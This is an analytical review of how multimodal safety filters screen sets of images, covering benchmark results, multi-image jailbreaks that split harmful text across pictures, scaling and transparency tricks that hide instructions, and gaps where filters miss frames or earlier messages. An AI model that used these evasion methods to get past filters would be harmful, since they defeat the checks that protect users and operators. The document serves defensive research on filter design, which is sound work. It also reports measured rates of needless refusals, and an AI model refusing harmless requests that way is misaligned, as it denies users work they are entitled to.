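General-purpose multimodal models accept several images at once, so Lv and colleagues tested them both with separate images in the same context and with all the images on one canvas. The table includes MiShield-8B, a filter the researchers trained for this task. The false-positive rates follow from the published precision and recall.

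| Model | Recall, separate images | False positives, separate images | Recall, composite | False positives, composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 75.61% | 6.27% | 58.54% | 10.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.08% | 16.38% | 64.11% | 8.71% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.06% | 18.82% | 71.43% | 9.76% |
| InternVL3-8B | 80.84% | 22.65% | 60.98% | 7.67% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 44.25% | 6.27% | 56.79% | 11.50% |
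| Qwen3-VL-8B | 44.95% | 3.83% | 40.42% | 1.05% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 39.37% | 2.44% | 31.71% | 0.35% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 5.57% | 0.70% | 9.41% | 1.39% |
| MiShield-8B | 91.99% | 9.76% | 70.03% | 3.14% |

Claude Opus 4.6 caught 270 of the 287 unsafe sets when it received the images separately and 184 when it received composites. Recall also fell by 17 points for GPT-5.4 and by 15 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

For some models, the fall in recall overstates the harm from using composites, because false positives fell too. Subtracting the false-positive rate from recall gives a rough measure of how well a model distinguishes unsafe sets from safe ones. On this measure, Gemini dropped only from 67 points to 62, so the main change was that it flagged fewer sets, safe or unsafe. Claude dropped from 78 to 55 and GPT-5.4 from 69 to 48. The decline is clearest for GPT-5.4, which missed more unsafe sets with composites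 and also wrongly flagged more safe ones.

InternVL3.5-8B is the main exception. With composites, its recall rose by about 13 points and its false positives by five. Llama Guard 4 also did slightly better with composites, catching 27 unsafe sets instead of 16. InternVL3.5-8B may be better at reading one picture than at relating several. This is not a general feature of small open models, because the older InternVL3-8B did better with separate images.

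Lv and colleagues did not test why composites are usually harder. Shrinking the pictures to fit the canvas may remove small details, or a model may process the canvas as a single scene and miss the sequence. An operator who pastes images together to use an existing moderation service may lose accuracy both because the service was built for single images and because even most models that can relate several images do worse on composites. The four commercial services might do better if they accepted separate images, but this test can't show by how much.

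The three models other than MiShield that caught more than 80% of unsafe sets when given separate images also wrongly flagged 16% to 23% of the safe ones. Claude's results also imply that it gave no usable verdict on another 47 safe sets, perhaps because a limit of 1,024 tokens cut some of its answers short. An operator using Claude who blocked every request without a verdict would block a third of the safe sets.

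### Training a filter to relate images

Lv and colleagues trained MiShield-8B from Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. A more capable model first wrote an analysis of each set of training images. The analysis listed three to five objects, people, actions or emotions in each image, described how they were related across the images, and concluded with what the set meant as a whole. The researchers then had each analysis shortened to three sentences, leaving out details that did not support the conclusion.

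They then trained MiShield to write the short analysis followed by the verdict. Let r be the analysis, y the verdict, "safe" or "unsafe", and P the instructions. Training reduces the average of

−log p(r, y | x₁, …, xₙ, P) = −log p(r | x₁, …, xₙ, P) − log p(y | r, x₁, …, xₙ, P),

where p is the probability the model gives to a text. The first term on the right is small when the model is likely to write the reference analysis after seeing the images. The last term is small when it is likely to reach the correct verdict from that analysis and the images. A filter trained only on verdicts would get no guidance on which details to connect.

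Training raised MiShield's recall on separate images from 44.95% to 91.99% (264 of 287 unsafe sets), while its false-positive rate rose from 3.83% to 9.76% (28 safe sets). After training, its recall exceeded its false-positive rate by 82 points, the largest difference in the test. This is good evidence that a small model can learn to find implied harm, because the untrained and trained versions have the same architecture and were evaluated on the same test.

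The size of the improvement is less certain. One pipeline produced both the training and test sets, so the test pictures resemble those MiShield was trained on. The safe and unsafe sets may also differ in style. AI models generated most of the unsafe images, while the paper describes the safe sets only as collected and then checked by people. If the safe sets contain more real photographs, MiShield could have learned partly to recognise generated pictures. GPT-5.4 and the other models that were not trained on these sets could not have learned this from them.

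Lv and colleagues also tested MiShield on categories of harm they had kept out of its training. Its accuracy was 86.7%, compared with 84.7% for GPT-5.4 and 63.5% for the untrained Qwen3-VL-8B. MiShield's lead over GPT-5.4 was two points here and six on the main test, so some of that larger lead probably came from familiar subjects. Its lead over the untrained model did not shrink, which suggests that it had learned more than a list of dangerous topics. But these sets came from the same collection, so the result does not rule out that MiShield relied partly on the collection's style.

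The training does not seem to have made MiShield bad at ordinary moderation. On two single-image tests, it scored close to the large commercial models, with 77.86% on UnsafeBench and 83.27% on LlavaGuard. The paper gives no scores for the untrained Qwen3-VL-8B on these tests, so MiShield may still have lost some accuracy.

It is unclear which part of the analysis helps most. Accuracy fell from 91.11% to 87.97% without the sentence about objects, to 90.07% without the one about relations, and to 90.42% without the one about the overall meaning. The last two results differ from the full version by only about four to six test sets, which could be chance. The paper also describes the shortened versions as trained from the smaller Qwen3-VL-4B, whose full version scored 87.63%. If that is correct, every shortened version did better than the full 4B version.

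### False alarms in ordinary traffic

Half of the sets in this test are unsafe, but in ordinary traffic harmful requests are much rarer. Let π be the share of requests that are harmful, R the filter's recall and F its false-positive rate. The share of alarms that are correct is then

πR / (πR + (1 − π)F).

Suppose 100 out of 100,000 requests are harmful. With MiShield's rates for separate images, the filter would correctly flag about 92 of them and wrongly flag about 9,750 harmless requests. A reviewer would have to read about 107 flagged requests to find one harmful one.

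With MiShield's rates for composites, there would be about 70 correct alarms and 3,100 false ones. The operator would miss 22 more harmful requests but have a third as many alarms to review. The false-positive rate would have to be about 0.09%, roughly a hundredth of its actual rate, for half of all alarms to be correct at MiShield's full recall. A test with 287 safe sets is too small to confirm a rate that low, because a filter that flagged none of them could still have a true false-positive rate of 1%.

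An operator could use a second filter to check only the requests the first one flags. If GPT-5.4 checked MiShield's alarms, and the two filters made independent errors, about 70 correct alarms and 611 false ones would remain. But images that mislead one filter are likely to mislead the other too, so more false alarms would probably remain.

The rate of one in 1,000 is only an illustration. Ordinary traffic may also be easier to judge than Lv and colleagues' safe sets, since most everyday photographs do not resemble evidence of a crime. A lower false-positive rate would make a joint filter much more practical, so operators need to measure that rate on their own traffic before deciding whether to block requests automatically.

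### Filters against a deliberate attack

Lv and colleagues' sets resemble pictures that someone might post online. *DMN* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) instead tests requests designed to make a model give harmful instructions. Its attack spreads the text of a harmful request across several images and adds related pictures and an unrelated task. A request contains about 19 images on average.

The researchers sent 500 such requests to each of ten models. Without an added defence, the average attack success rate was 89.32% when GPT-4 judged the answers. Two other judging methods gave averages of 83.80% and 87.90%, so the high rate does not depend much on the judge.

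| Defence | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None added | 89.32% |
| QwenGuard | 78.46% |
| Self-Reminder | 72.02% |
| ECSO | 66.18% |
| AdaShield-S | 65.20% |
| GPT-5 filter warned about multi-image attacks | 28.86% |

QwenGuard and the GPT-5 filter screen requests before they reach the answering model, while the other three defences change the input. QwenGuard reduced successful attacks by about 12%, and the GPT-5 filter by about 68%.

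The difference between the two filters does not cleanly measure the benefit of joint screening. QwenGuard is based on a 7-billion-parameter model, while GPT-5 is a much more capable general-purpose model. GPT-5 was also instructed to consider all the images and text together, to be highly sensitive to risk, and to choose "dangerous" in borderline cases. Xu and colleagues do not say whether QwenGuard received the images separately or together. If it received them together, the whole difference must come from the models and their instructions.

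GPT-5 was also one of the ten answering models, and without an added defence it gave harmful answers to 83.2% of the requests. Yet most attacks failed when a GPT-5 filter screened the requests first. A model that answers a harmful request may therefore be able to detect the harm when screening is its only task. Developers might block many more attacks by having the same model screen requests in a separate step, although each request would then cost more to process.

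To check for false positives, Xu and colleagues ran the GPT-5 filter on 200 requests from a test of ordinary reasoning across images. It blocked five of them (2.5%), but the sample is small, so the true rate for such requests could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 6%. Xu and colleagues also note that a few of the 200 requests were somewhat harmful, so some of the blocks may not have been mistakes. The sample does not show how often the filter would block legitimate requests about sensitive subjects, such as a lawyer's set of evidence photographs. A determined attacker would also adapt the attack to the new filter, which the researchers did not do.

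The paper also compares split and unsplit text without an added filter. The harmful requests succeeded 7.32% of the time when typed as ordinary text, 34.56% when the text was in one image, and 48.44% when it was split across several. In another of the paper's tests, the rate for split text was 51.58%. Putting the text in an image therefore raised the rate more than splitting it did. Within the full attack, splitting raised the success rate from 81.52% to 89.32%.

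Adding blank images made almost no difference, so the number of images alone does not explain the increase. These results are for the answering models. Xu and colleagues did not test whether split text was harder for either filter to detect.

### The same filter with one image or several

A clean test would run one filter twice on the same requests with the same instructions, first on each image separately and then on all of them together. *The Temporal Moderation Gap* (Cao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) came closer to this, using frames from AI-generated videos. In its harmful clips, an action becomes apparent over time, although the frames that a safety check samples appear harmless.

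Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open multimodal model, flagged 56 of 64 such clips (87.5%) when it received eight frames together and 20 (31.2%) when it received one frame at a time. It flagged none of the harmless comparison clips when it received their eight frames together.

The selection of clips exaggerates this difference. Cao and colleagues kept clips that another classifier passed frame by frame and that Qwen2.5-VL itself judged harmful as a whole. They call their use of the same model as judge and filter partly circular. They also asked the model to judge the action as a whole when it saw the eight frames, but told it to ignore any context when it saw a single frame.

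A study with 110 people provides a more independent check. Each participant rated both harmful and harmless clips, all presented in the same way. A rating above 50 out of 100 counted as a decision to block.

| What people saw | Harmful clips blocked | Harmless clips blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Video in its original order | 70.6% | 5.0% |
| Eight frames together | 59.8% | 4.6% |
| Video with shuffled frames | 16.0% | 4.6% |
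| Reversed video | 12.9% | 5.0% |
| One frame | 9.8% | 4.6% |

People who saw eight frames together blocked about six times as many harmful clips as those who saw one frame, with no increase in false positives. But a per-image filter would check all eight frames, giving it eight chances to flag a clip. If each check blocked clips at the same rates as people who saw one frame, and the errors were independent, the filter would block 56% of harmful clips and 31% of harmless ones. Both rates would probably be lower in practice because frames from the same clip look alike. People who saw the frames together had about the same recall as the 56% estimate, with far fewer false positives.

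Some harmful clips pass only because the filter skips frames. A check of eight frames per clip passed 107 generated clips that Qwen2.5-VL classified as harmful. Checking all 97 frames caught 35 of them, so an operator can fix those misses without joint screening. In the other 72 clips, every frame passed when checked separately.

The results for shuffled and reversed videos show that the order of the images can matter too. Some filters lose this information even when they receive every image. Suppose a filter turns each image into a list of numbers ψ(x), adds the lists together and bases its verdict only on the sum:

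f(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = Φ(ψ(x₁) + ψ(x₂) + … + ψ(xₙ)),

where Φ turns the sum into a verdict. Changing the order of the images doesn't change the sum, so it can't change the verdict either. Such a filter would treat three cards that read "Nobody likes Tom" exactly like the same cards arranged as "Tom likes nobody". Cao and colleagues prove this for any filter that combines frames without regard to order.

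They also tested X-CLIP, a model that measures how well a video matches a text. It does not fit the formula exactly, but its average score for 168 ordinary action videos barely changed when they shuffled the frames, from 0.2429 to 0.2430. Qwen2.5-VL was more sensitive to order, but less so than people. It judged 54% of the shuffled harmful clips harmful, while a majority of viewers did so for only 11%. A joint filter can therefore flag harmful clips partly because their contents look suspicious in any order.

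Attackers can adapt to a filter that takes order into account. When Cao and colleagues searched for prompts that would evade their own filter, its ability to tell harmful clips from shuffled copies fell almost to chance. But the clips that evaded it were harmful in any order, which tended to make the harm visible in single frames, where a per-frame check could catch it. Using both checks kept the attacker's success rate near 30%. This is a good reason to keep per-image screening when adding joint screening.

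## Why is meaning harder to reassemble than packets?

Once a detector has every fragment of a packet, it can put them in order and search the result for a signature. A joint filter that has every image in a request must still work out how the images relate and whether that relation is harmful, and the images carry no labels indicating either.

### What the labels settle

A fragment's identification number, offset and "more fragments" flag let the receiver rebuild the packet without interpreting its contents. A request with several images has rough equivalents, because the images arrive together, usually as an ordered list with an end. But the list fixes only each image's position. Someone who sends photographs of a ladder against a house, an open upstairs window and an empty jewellery box may be planning a burglary or reporting one to an insurer, and the list is the same in both cases.

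The last fragment of a packet also lets the receiver calculate the total length, so the receiver can tell when a piece is missing. A filter has no such test for the meaning of a set of images. A fourth photograph showing an insurance claim form would make the burglary report much more likely, but nothing in the first three shows that a fourth is needed.

The meaning of even a complete set of images may depend on facts that none of them contain. *Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output* (2024), a study of harmless pictures paired with harmless texts, identifies three abilities a model needs to handle such pairs safely: integrating the picture with the text, knowing relevant facts such as laws and customs, and reasoning about what the user intends and what the answer could lead to. Seeing the insult in the photographs of the football team and the snails takes all three, whereas rebuilding a packet takes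 only mechanical integration.

| | Fragmented packet | Literal splitting | Implied harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which pieces belong together | Identification number | Usually clear from the text or picture | Open to interpretation |
| Order | Offset | List order, grammar or matching edges | Can suggest a story without fixing it |
| Missing pieces | Gaps in the buffer | Often a broken sentence or a hole in the picture | No general test |
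| Correct results | One for a given receiver | Usually one | Often several |
| Finding the harm | Search for a signature | Run a text or image filter on the result | Infer it from the images, text and purpose |
| Checking the result | Compare the bytes | Compare with the original | Ask people, who may disagree |

### Literal splitting is close to the packet case

A filter can treat the library cards much like fragments, joining the words and checking the sentence. Six cards have 720 possible orders, but most of them are not sentences, so grammar provides some of the ordering information that offsets provide for fragments. Lines and colours that continue across the cuts give a similar clue to the order of a picture's tiles.

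These clues are less reliable than an offset, since the cards "Nobody", "likes" and "Tom" make a grammatical sentence in either direction. A filter without the order can check both readings, but checking every possible reading takes little computation for three cards and a lot for thirty.

After recovering the text, the filter still has to judge it. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) distinguish syntactic checks, which look for a pattern in a text, from semantic checks, which judge what the text means. Searching for "/cgi-bin/phf" is a syntactic check because it only tests whether those characters are present. A match doesn't reveal the sender's purpose, since an administrator testing their own server would send the same request and set off the same alarm. The detector would still have done its job, which is to report such requests.

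Flagging "Nobody wants you here" requires a semantic check, which text filters already perform on ordinary messages. When the harm is implied, the filter has no pattern to search for and no sentence to classify.

### People read the same pieces differently

*The Hateful Memes Challenge* (Kiela, Firooz and colleagues at Facebook, 2020) illustrates the problem with a picture of a skunk and the caption "love the way you smell today". The combination is mean, but it becomes harmless if the skunk is replaced with roses, or the caption with a remark about how skunks smell. The researchers built a collection of 10,000 memes that included many such harmless variants of hateful ones, so that a model could not succeed by using the picture or the caption alone.

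They also supplied each caption as text, so the models had the pieces without having to read the caption in the picture. On a test set that was half hateful, the most accurate model was right 69.5% of the time, compared with 62.8% for a model that used only the caption and 84.7% for trained people. Models have improved greatly since 2020, though hateful memes were still the hardest images in *SingGuard*'s tests.

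The human result also matters, because people's judgments are the standard for the filter. Kiela and colleagues measured how far their annotators agreed with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the share of cases on which two annotators agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The annotators scored 0.68, which the researchers call moderate. If chance alone would produce agreement on half the memes, this corresponds to agreement on about 84%. The annotators had four hours of training and a written definition of hate speech, and the researchers discarded memes on which even experts disagreed.

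Operating systems also differ in how they reassemble overlapping fragments, but each one follows a fixed rule that testers can discover and a detector can copy. When annotators using the same definition reach different verdicts on the same meme, the detector has no such rule to copy.

### Harm from a picture and a question

Similar problems arise with a single image when the user adds a question. In an example from *Multimodal Situational Safety* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a user asks how to practise running. The question is harmless beside a picture of a clear walkway, but the model should warn the user if the picture shows a cliff edge. The researchers built a test called MSSBench from 1,960 such pairs, half of them safe, and Ding and colleagues later used it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best of the eight models tested on the test's chat questions, but it was right in only 43.5% of the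 unsafe situations, compared with 94.8% of the safe ones.

*Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output* required both the picture and the text to be free of obvious harm. The safety filters of two commercial services, one running GPT-4V and the other Gemini, rated about 95% of the inputs safe. The researchers took this to confirm that the inputs were harmless, but it also means the filters would have let nearly all of these requests through. GPT-4V itself gave safe responses to 53% of the 167 cases that people had written, and 13 of the 15 models tested scored below 50%.

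*CSR-Bench* (2026) expresses the same idea in terms of probability. In its test cases, the probability that the request is risky (R) is low given the picture (V) alone or the text (T) alone. A model can answer correctly only by estimating P(R | V, T), the probability of risk given both.

Models often identify the dangerous part of an image without recognising the risk. In *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Xiao, Cui and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen3-VL-8B responded safely 98.3% of the time when the harm was in the text but only 53.3% when it was in the image. They read 200 of its failures. In 37%, the model seemed to overlook the risk in the image. In the other 63%, it responded to the risky element without recognising what it implied. In one case, the model correctly identified a firearm and then gave advice about changing its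 parts.

Zhou and colleagues separated these difficulties more directly with household robot tasks. Turning on a microwave, for example, is safe unless there is a knife inside. In their standard method, one copy of a model decided what to check in the scene and another judged whether the task was safe. The researchers then gave the models part of the answer.

| Information supplied | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
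|---|---|---|
| None | 62.1% correct | 69.0% correct |
| What to check | 76.3% correct | 82.2% correct |
| What is actually there | 83.6% correct | 87.1% correct |

Knowing what to check helped most, adding 14 points for Claude and 13 for GPT-4o. A network signature gives a detector this information in advance. Telling the models what was there added another seven and five points, respectively. They still misjudged 16% and 13% of the tasks, although they no longer had to find or recognise anything.

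The verdict can also depend on the user's purpose. *MTMCS-Bench* (Liu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) contains pairs of conversations about the same picture. In one pair, the picture shows hikers near a cliff edge, and the user eventually asks which rocks might give way. The question is sensible if the user began by asking about safety precautions, but alarming if they began by saying they wanted to hurt someone. A filter that received only the picture and the later question would give the same verdict in both conversations and be wrong about one of them. Users can also conceal or lie about their purpose, and a filter has no equivalent of a checksum to test what they say.

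### Two opposite errors

A filter that infers a story from several images can mistake innocent activity for a crime, or a crime for innocent activity. Lv and colleagues found both errors. GPT-5.4 classified images of collectibles, cash changing hands and handwritten records as an illegal deal. The correct label was "safe", because the pictures were consistent with hobbyists trading. MiShield, the filter they trained, made the opposite mistake with pictures that included coloured tablets, a plastic bag and a digital scale. It interpreted them as someone weighing and bagging sweets, while the annotators judged that the set showed drug packaging.

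Both mistakes come from filling in what the images leave out. A filter that treated ambiguous images as harmful more often would catch the tablets but wrongly flag more collectors, while a more lenient one would clear the collectors but miss more drug packaging.

Moving the filter's threshold therefore reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. To reduce both, the filter has to score harmful sets above harmless ones more often.

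Two of MiShield's mistakes show how hard this can be. One set of images, labelled "safe", showed a meat stall and then anatomical models. Another, labelled "unsafe" because it suggested human butchery, showed a butcher's counter and then men in lab coats handling mannequins. MiShield flagged the first set and passed the second. If MiShield scored each set and flagged those above a threshold, the safe set must have scored higher than the unsafe one, so no threshold would have got both right. A reasonable person might also have swapped the two labels.

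MiShield did better on regulated goods and violence than on gore and sexual content. The evidence for the first two is often a concrete object or action. Lv and colleagues point out that red liquid can pass for food or art, and suggestive pictures can resemble ordinary fashion photographs.

Other studies found the same tension in models that answer requests. When Zhou and colleagues told models to judge explicitly whether a request was safe, they recognised more unsafe situations but became less accurate in safe ones. Liu and colleagues tested 15 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which tended either to miss risks that developed gradually or to refuse harmless conversations. Five added safeguards fixed only some of these failures. *Steering Multimodal Large Language Models Decoding for Context-Aware Safety* (2025) tests whether models recognise unsafe situations and whether they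 refuse harmless requests, but acknowledges that some examples near the boundary remain subjective.

Better training can reduce both errors at once. Cai and colleagues measured harmful answers and needless refusals on a benchmark called USBBench.

| Model | Harmful answers | Needless refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.8% | 25.8% |
| GPT-4o | 72.8% | 3.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 75.3% | 4.7% |
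| Qwen2.5-VL-7B after their training | 42.4% | 2.8% |

Between Claude and GPT-4o, the model that refused more gave fewer harmful answers, which is the usual trade-off. The trained Qwen model improved on both measures, so its gain did not come simply from refusing more often. It still gave harmful answers to more than 40% of the risky requests.

Xiao and colleagues found a possible reason why both can improve. They recorded a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, for harmful texts it refused and for risky combinations of picture and text it answered. They then calculated

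v = μ(refused) − μ(answered),

where μ is the average of the activations over each group. Adding v to the activations made the model more likely to refuse. In most layers, this affected harmless requests too, but at layer 16 of Qwen3-VL-8B it raised the tendency to refuse much more for risky requests than for harmless ones. The model therefore already computed something that helped to separate the two, although it was not using it well enough to refuse.

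### What theory rules out

Glukhov and colleagues argue that filters have limits that no amount of training can remove, because a user can collect permitted pieces and combine them where the filter can't see. Suppose a school allows its AI assistant to help with single paragraphs but not to write whole essays. A pupil can ask for the opening in one conversation, the middle in another and the ending in a third. Every answer follows the rule, but the pupil still ends up with an essay.

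The argument assumes that the filter judges each conversation separately and that the user knows how the pieces fit together. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the second assumption can be demanding. A model allowed to output single letters can in principle spell out any text, but a user who knows which letters to ask for already has the text.

When a request contains several images, the model rather than the user has to combine the pieces, so they must all arrive together, and a joint filter can receive them all too. An operator who screens the images one at a time gives up this advantage, as if the images had arrived in separate conversations. For a single request, the argument therefore counts against per-image screening but not against joint screening. It does apply when a user spreads the images over several conversations and combines the answers afterwards.

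Glukhov and colleagues also use Rice's theorem, which implies that no algorithm can decide for every possible program whether that program's behaviour is permitted. They note that the theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, which have finite memory. It also rules out only an algorithm that never makes a mistake, so it does not limit how many ordinary requests a filter can judge correctly.

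Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, for some models, no filter that runs much faster than the model it protects can distinguish certain harmful prompts from innocent ones. The proof assumes that the filter cannot inspect the model's internal workings and has to let ordinary prompts through. It also assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which are sealed messages that anyone can open, but only after a set amount of computation.

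The theorem shows only that such models can exist, and current models may not be among them. Ball and colleagues admit that the model in their proof behaves in a contrived way, but they argue that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial until someone exploited them. They cite the theft of more than $60 million through a flaw in Ethereum smart contracts in 2016. This is a good reason not to treat a fast filter as a guarantee.

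But the theorem concerns prompts whose content the filter has too little computing time to uncover, so they are more like encrypted traffic than fragments. It doesn't explain why filters miss implied harm. The insult in the photographs of the football team and the snails isn't hidden in this way. A small filter that misses it lacks knowledge or training, and training can help, as it did for MiShield.

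An operator can also avoid this theorem by giving the same input to a filter as capable as the model, because the filter then has time for any computation the model can do. Ball and colleagues ask how anyone would ensure that such a filter is aligned, and why an operator would still need the untrusted model. Xu and colleagues' experiment partly answers this, because GPT-5 was much better at screening their requests than at refusing them. A model that isn't safe enough to work without a filter may therefore still be useful as a filter.

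However, two copies of a model have the same gaps in knowledge. If those gaps include the fact that two cleaning products give off a toxic gas when mixed, the filter lets an innocent user's question through, and the model's answer may put that user in danger.

Other theorems by Ball and colleagues apply even to more capable filters. Two of them cover any filter that runs in polynomial time, which includes essentially all practical algorithms, but they require the model to cooperate with attackers by sharing a secret key with them or having a public key that they can use. Another theorem, about filters that check answers, shows that some models could give harmful answers that no efficient filter can distinguish from harmless ones, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. This theorem matters when the harm is hard to recognise in the answer. Ball and colleagues give the example of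 a complex business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain clients, which is much harder to catch than an explicit insult.

A filter can still reduce risk despite these results. Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating harmful requests as a security problem and adding measures such as access controls and user monitoring, which can make even an imperfect filter more useful. Suppose a filter has MiShield's error rates and its errors are independent. If someone sends ten harmful requests, there is a 57% chance that at least one gets through, but the filter will flag about nine. An ordinary user who sends ten harmless requests will trigger about one alarm on average, and only about one such user in 700 will trigger five or more. An operator could therefore investigate accounts with repeated alarms instead of acting on each alarm separately. In practice the errors would not be independent.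 For example, a dealer in collectibles who regularly photographs stock, cash and receipts might be flagged nearly every time.

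## In what other ways can the filter and the model see different inputs?

Even a filter that receives every image in a request can check something different from what the model receives. Ptacek and Newsham argued that any difference in how a detector and a receiver handled a packet could let an attack through, even without fragments. A safety filter is usually separate software from the model, with its own rules for the size, format and number of images. It may lack images from earlier messages, and when overloaded it may not check a request at all.

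In the simplest case, no image reaches the filter. The two text-only filters in *0%, 45%, or 99%* blocked 100 and 81 of 100 harmful requests sent as text, but none of the same requests sent as pictures of text. They also blocked none of 200 harmless requests sent as pictures, so their false-positive rate was zero only because they received no text to check. Without a filter, the open model Pixtral-12B gave harmful answers to 60% of the harmful pictures. The rate was about the same with either text-only filter and 2% with a filter that accepts images.

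Testers can also create a mismatch by giving a filter information it wouldn't have once deployed. In the same study, a text filter blocked 28 to 30 of 100 disguised requests when it received them as an attacker would send them, but 98 when the researchers gave it the plain request behind each one. No deployed filter gets the plain version, so only the lower figures indicate how it would perform.

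### One file, several pictures

Many models shrink large images before processing them, and they follow different rules. Suppose a user uploads a screenshot of 3,840 by 2,160 pixels with letters 30 pixels high. Under the rules that Anthropic and OpenAI publish, five combinations of model and setting would process it at these sizes:

| Model and setting | Size in pixels | Height of the letters |
|---|---|---|
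| GPT-6 Astra, default | 3,840 × 2,160 | 30 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2,576 × 1,449 | 20 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1,456 × 819 | 11 |
| GPT-5.1, default | 1,365 × 768 | 11 |
| GPT-6 Astra, low detail | 512 × 288 | 4 |

If an operator used the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5 to screen requests for Claude Opus 5.5, the filter would get about a third of the pixels that Opus gets. Letters four pixels high are barely legible, so a filter running at low detail could miss text that the answering model reads easily.

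Composite images lose even more detail. Nine pictures of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels in a three-by-three grid make a canvas of 3,000 by 3,000, which Claude Haiku 4.5 would shrink to 1,092 by 1,092, leaving each picture 364 pixels wide. All nine would keep their full size if the operator sent them separately.

The models also divide pictures differently. GPT-5.1 covers this screenshot with six tiles of up to 512 pixels a side, while GPT-6 Astra uses 32-pixel patches and Claude uses 28-pixel patches, so a boundary may cut through a word in one system but not in another. It is unclear how often this would change a filter's decision.

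An image can also look harmless at full size but contain readable instructions after software scales it down, as the security company Trail of Bits demonstrated in *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025). The company produced this effect in several Google products, including one that kept displaying the full-size image while the model received the smaller one. The tests deceived the person who uploaded the image, not a filter, but a filter that checks the full-size upload could miss the instructions for the same reason.

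Transparency causes a similar problem. Some image files record how transparent each pixel is, so how the image looks depends on what is behind it. A black logo with a transparent background is easy to read on a white page but disappears on a black one. Software that converts such a file has to choose a background or ignore the transparency, so two programs can produce different pictures from the same file.

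Xia and Chen tested 6,500 specially made images on 100 image recognition systems and found that the systems recognised something other than what people saw. They also developed a method that detected these images in all their tests. Systems can also differ from one another. *Exploiting Alpha Transparency In Language And Vision-Based AI Systems* (2024) reports that transparency misled GPT-4V. Google's Bard seemed immune, but a later version of the method worked on its successor, Gemini. Current models may handle transparency better, but an operator can't assume that a filter and a model from different companies handle it the same way.

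Phones often store a photograph sideways, with an instruction in the file for rotating it. Anthropic corrects the orientation before Claude processes the picture. A filter that ignores the rotation instruction gets the picture sideways, and OpenAI warns that its models may misinterpret rotated or upside-down text and images.

### Frames and images that the filter never gets

The filter and the model may also process different frames of an animated image or video. Claude uses only the first frame of an animation. Suppose a filter does the same, and an application sends it the original file but extracts all the frames for the model. The filter then checks only the first frame, while the model receives all of them.

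Many video models take 8, 16 or 32 evenly spaced frames, however long the video is. Sixteen frames from a two-minute video are about eight seconds apart, so a four-second scene can fall between two of them. In *Failures to Surface Harmful Contents in Video Large Language Models* (2025), Cao, Song and colleagues inserted short harmful clips into ordinary videos and had five open video models describe the videos. On average, the descriptions left out 91% of the crime clips, 99% of the violent clips and all the pornographic ones.

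Using the same frames for the filter and the model would remove only one difference between them. Even when the harmful footage was visible in every frame, the models failed to mention 82% to 93% of it on average, depending on the type of harm. Cao, Song and colleagues also tested one model's vision encoder separately, and it recognised harmful videos significantly more often than the complete model did. Some information was therefore available inside the model but did not affect its description. These models were fairly small, so larger ones may do better.

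Limits on the number of images leave gaps that are easier to find. If an application sends Claude 100 images but sends a filter only the first 20, the filter misses the other 80. An operator can use the coverage report from AWS to block any request in which the guardrail checked fewer images than the request contained, much as a receiver does not reassemble a packet that is missing fragments.

Limits on file format and size can cause the same problem. The image filter from AWS accepts only PNG and JPEG files of up to 4 MB, while Claude also accepts GIF, WebP and larger files. An application therefore has to convert or shrink some images before filtering them. If it changes only the filter's copy, the filter and the model see different inputs.

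### Converting each image once

An application can avoid most of these differences by preparing each image once and sending the same result to both the filter and the model. This applies the idea of a traffic normaliser to images.

| Possible difference | What the application does first |
|---|---|
| Size | Shrinks the image to fit both systems' limits |
| Transparency | Puts the image on a fixed background colour |
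| Rotation | Turns the picture and deletes the note |
| Animation or video | Selects the frames and sends them as still images |
| File format | Saves the image in a format both systems accept |
| Web link | Downloads the image once and sends the file itself |

The conversion doesn't have to detect anything suspicious. If scaling reveals hidden text, both the filter and the model receive that text. Anything the fixed background hides reaches neither of them. Downloading a linked image only once matters because the file at that address could change between downloads.

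Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* gives developers the exact rule Claude uses to resize images and recommends resizing them before uploading. This is meant to make positions in Claude's answers match the developer's copy of the image, but it also lets a filter check the image Claude will see. Developers can also have the service reject an oversized image instead of shrinking it, which guards against unnoticed changes, such as a switch to a model with a lower size limit. This setting doesn't work for PDF pages, which Anthropic converts to images at sizes the developer doesn't control.

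The main drawback is lost detail. If Claude Haiku 4.5 is the filter, an operator would have to shrink the screenshot to fit its limits and give Claude Opus 5.5 the same smaller version, losing about two-thirds of the pixels Opus could otherwise use. Trail of Bits recommends avoiding scaling by limiting the dimensions of uploads. That keeps every pixel but rejects many ordinary phone photographs unless the user shrinks them first.

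A filter that processes images as the model does avoids this trade-off. Meta says Llama Guard 4 has the same vision encoder as Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick, two of the models it is meant to protect. According to NVIDIA's *meta / llama-guard-4-12b*, Meta made the filter by removing parts of Scout and training the rest to classify content. But Llama Guard 4 caught less than 6% of Lv and colleagues' unsafe image sets, so a filter can process images much as a capable model does and still judge them poorly.

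### Pieces that arrive at different times

Suppose the four cards of "Nobody wants you here" arrive in separate messages. With Anthropic's interface, each new request contains the whole conversation, so the model has all four cards by the fourth message. A filter that checks only the newest message gets one card each time and finds nothing harmful.

Within a conversation this is easy to fix, because the application already has the earlier messages and can send them to the filter. It has to send the images themselves, because developers can upload an image to Anthropic once and then refer to it by an ID, which another company's filter can't use to retrieve the image.

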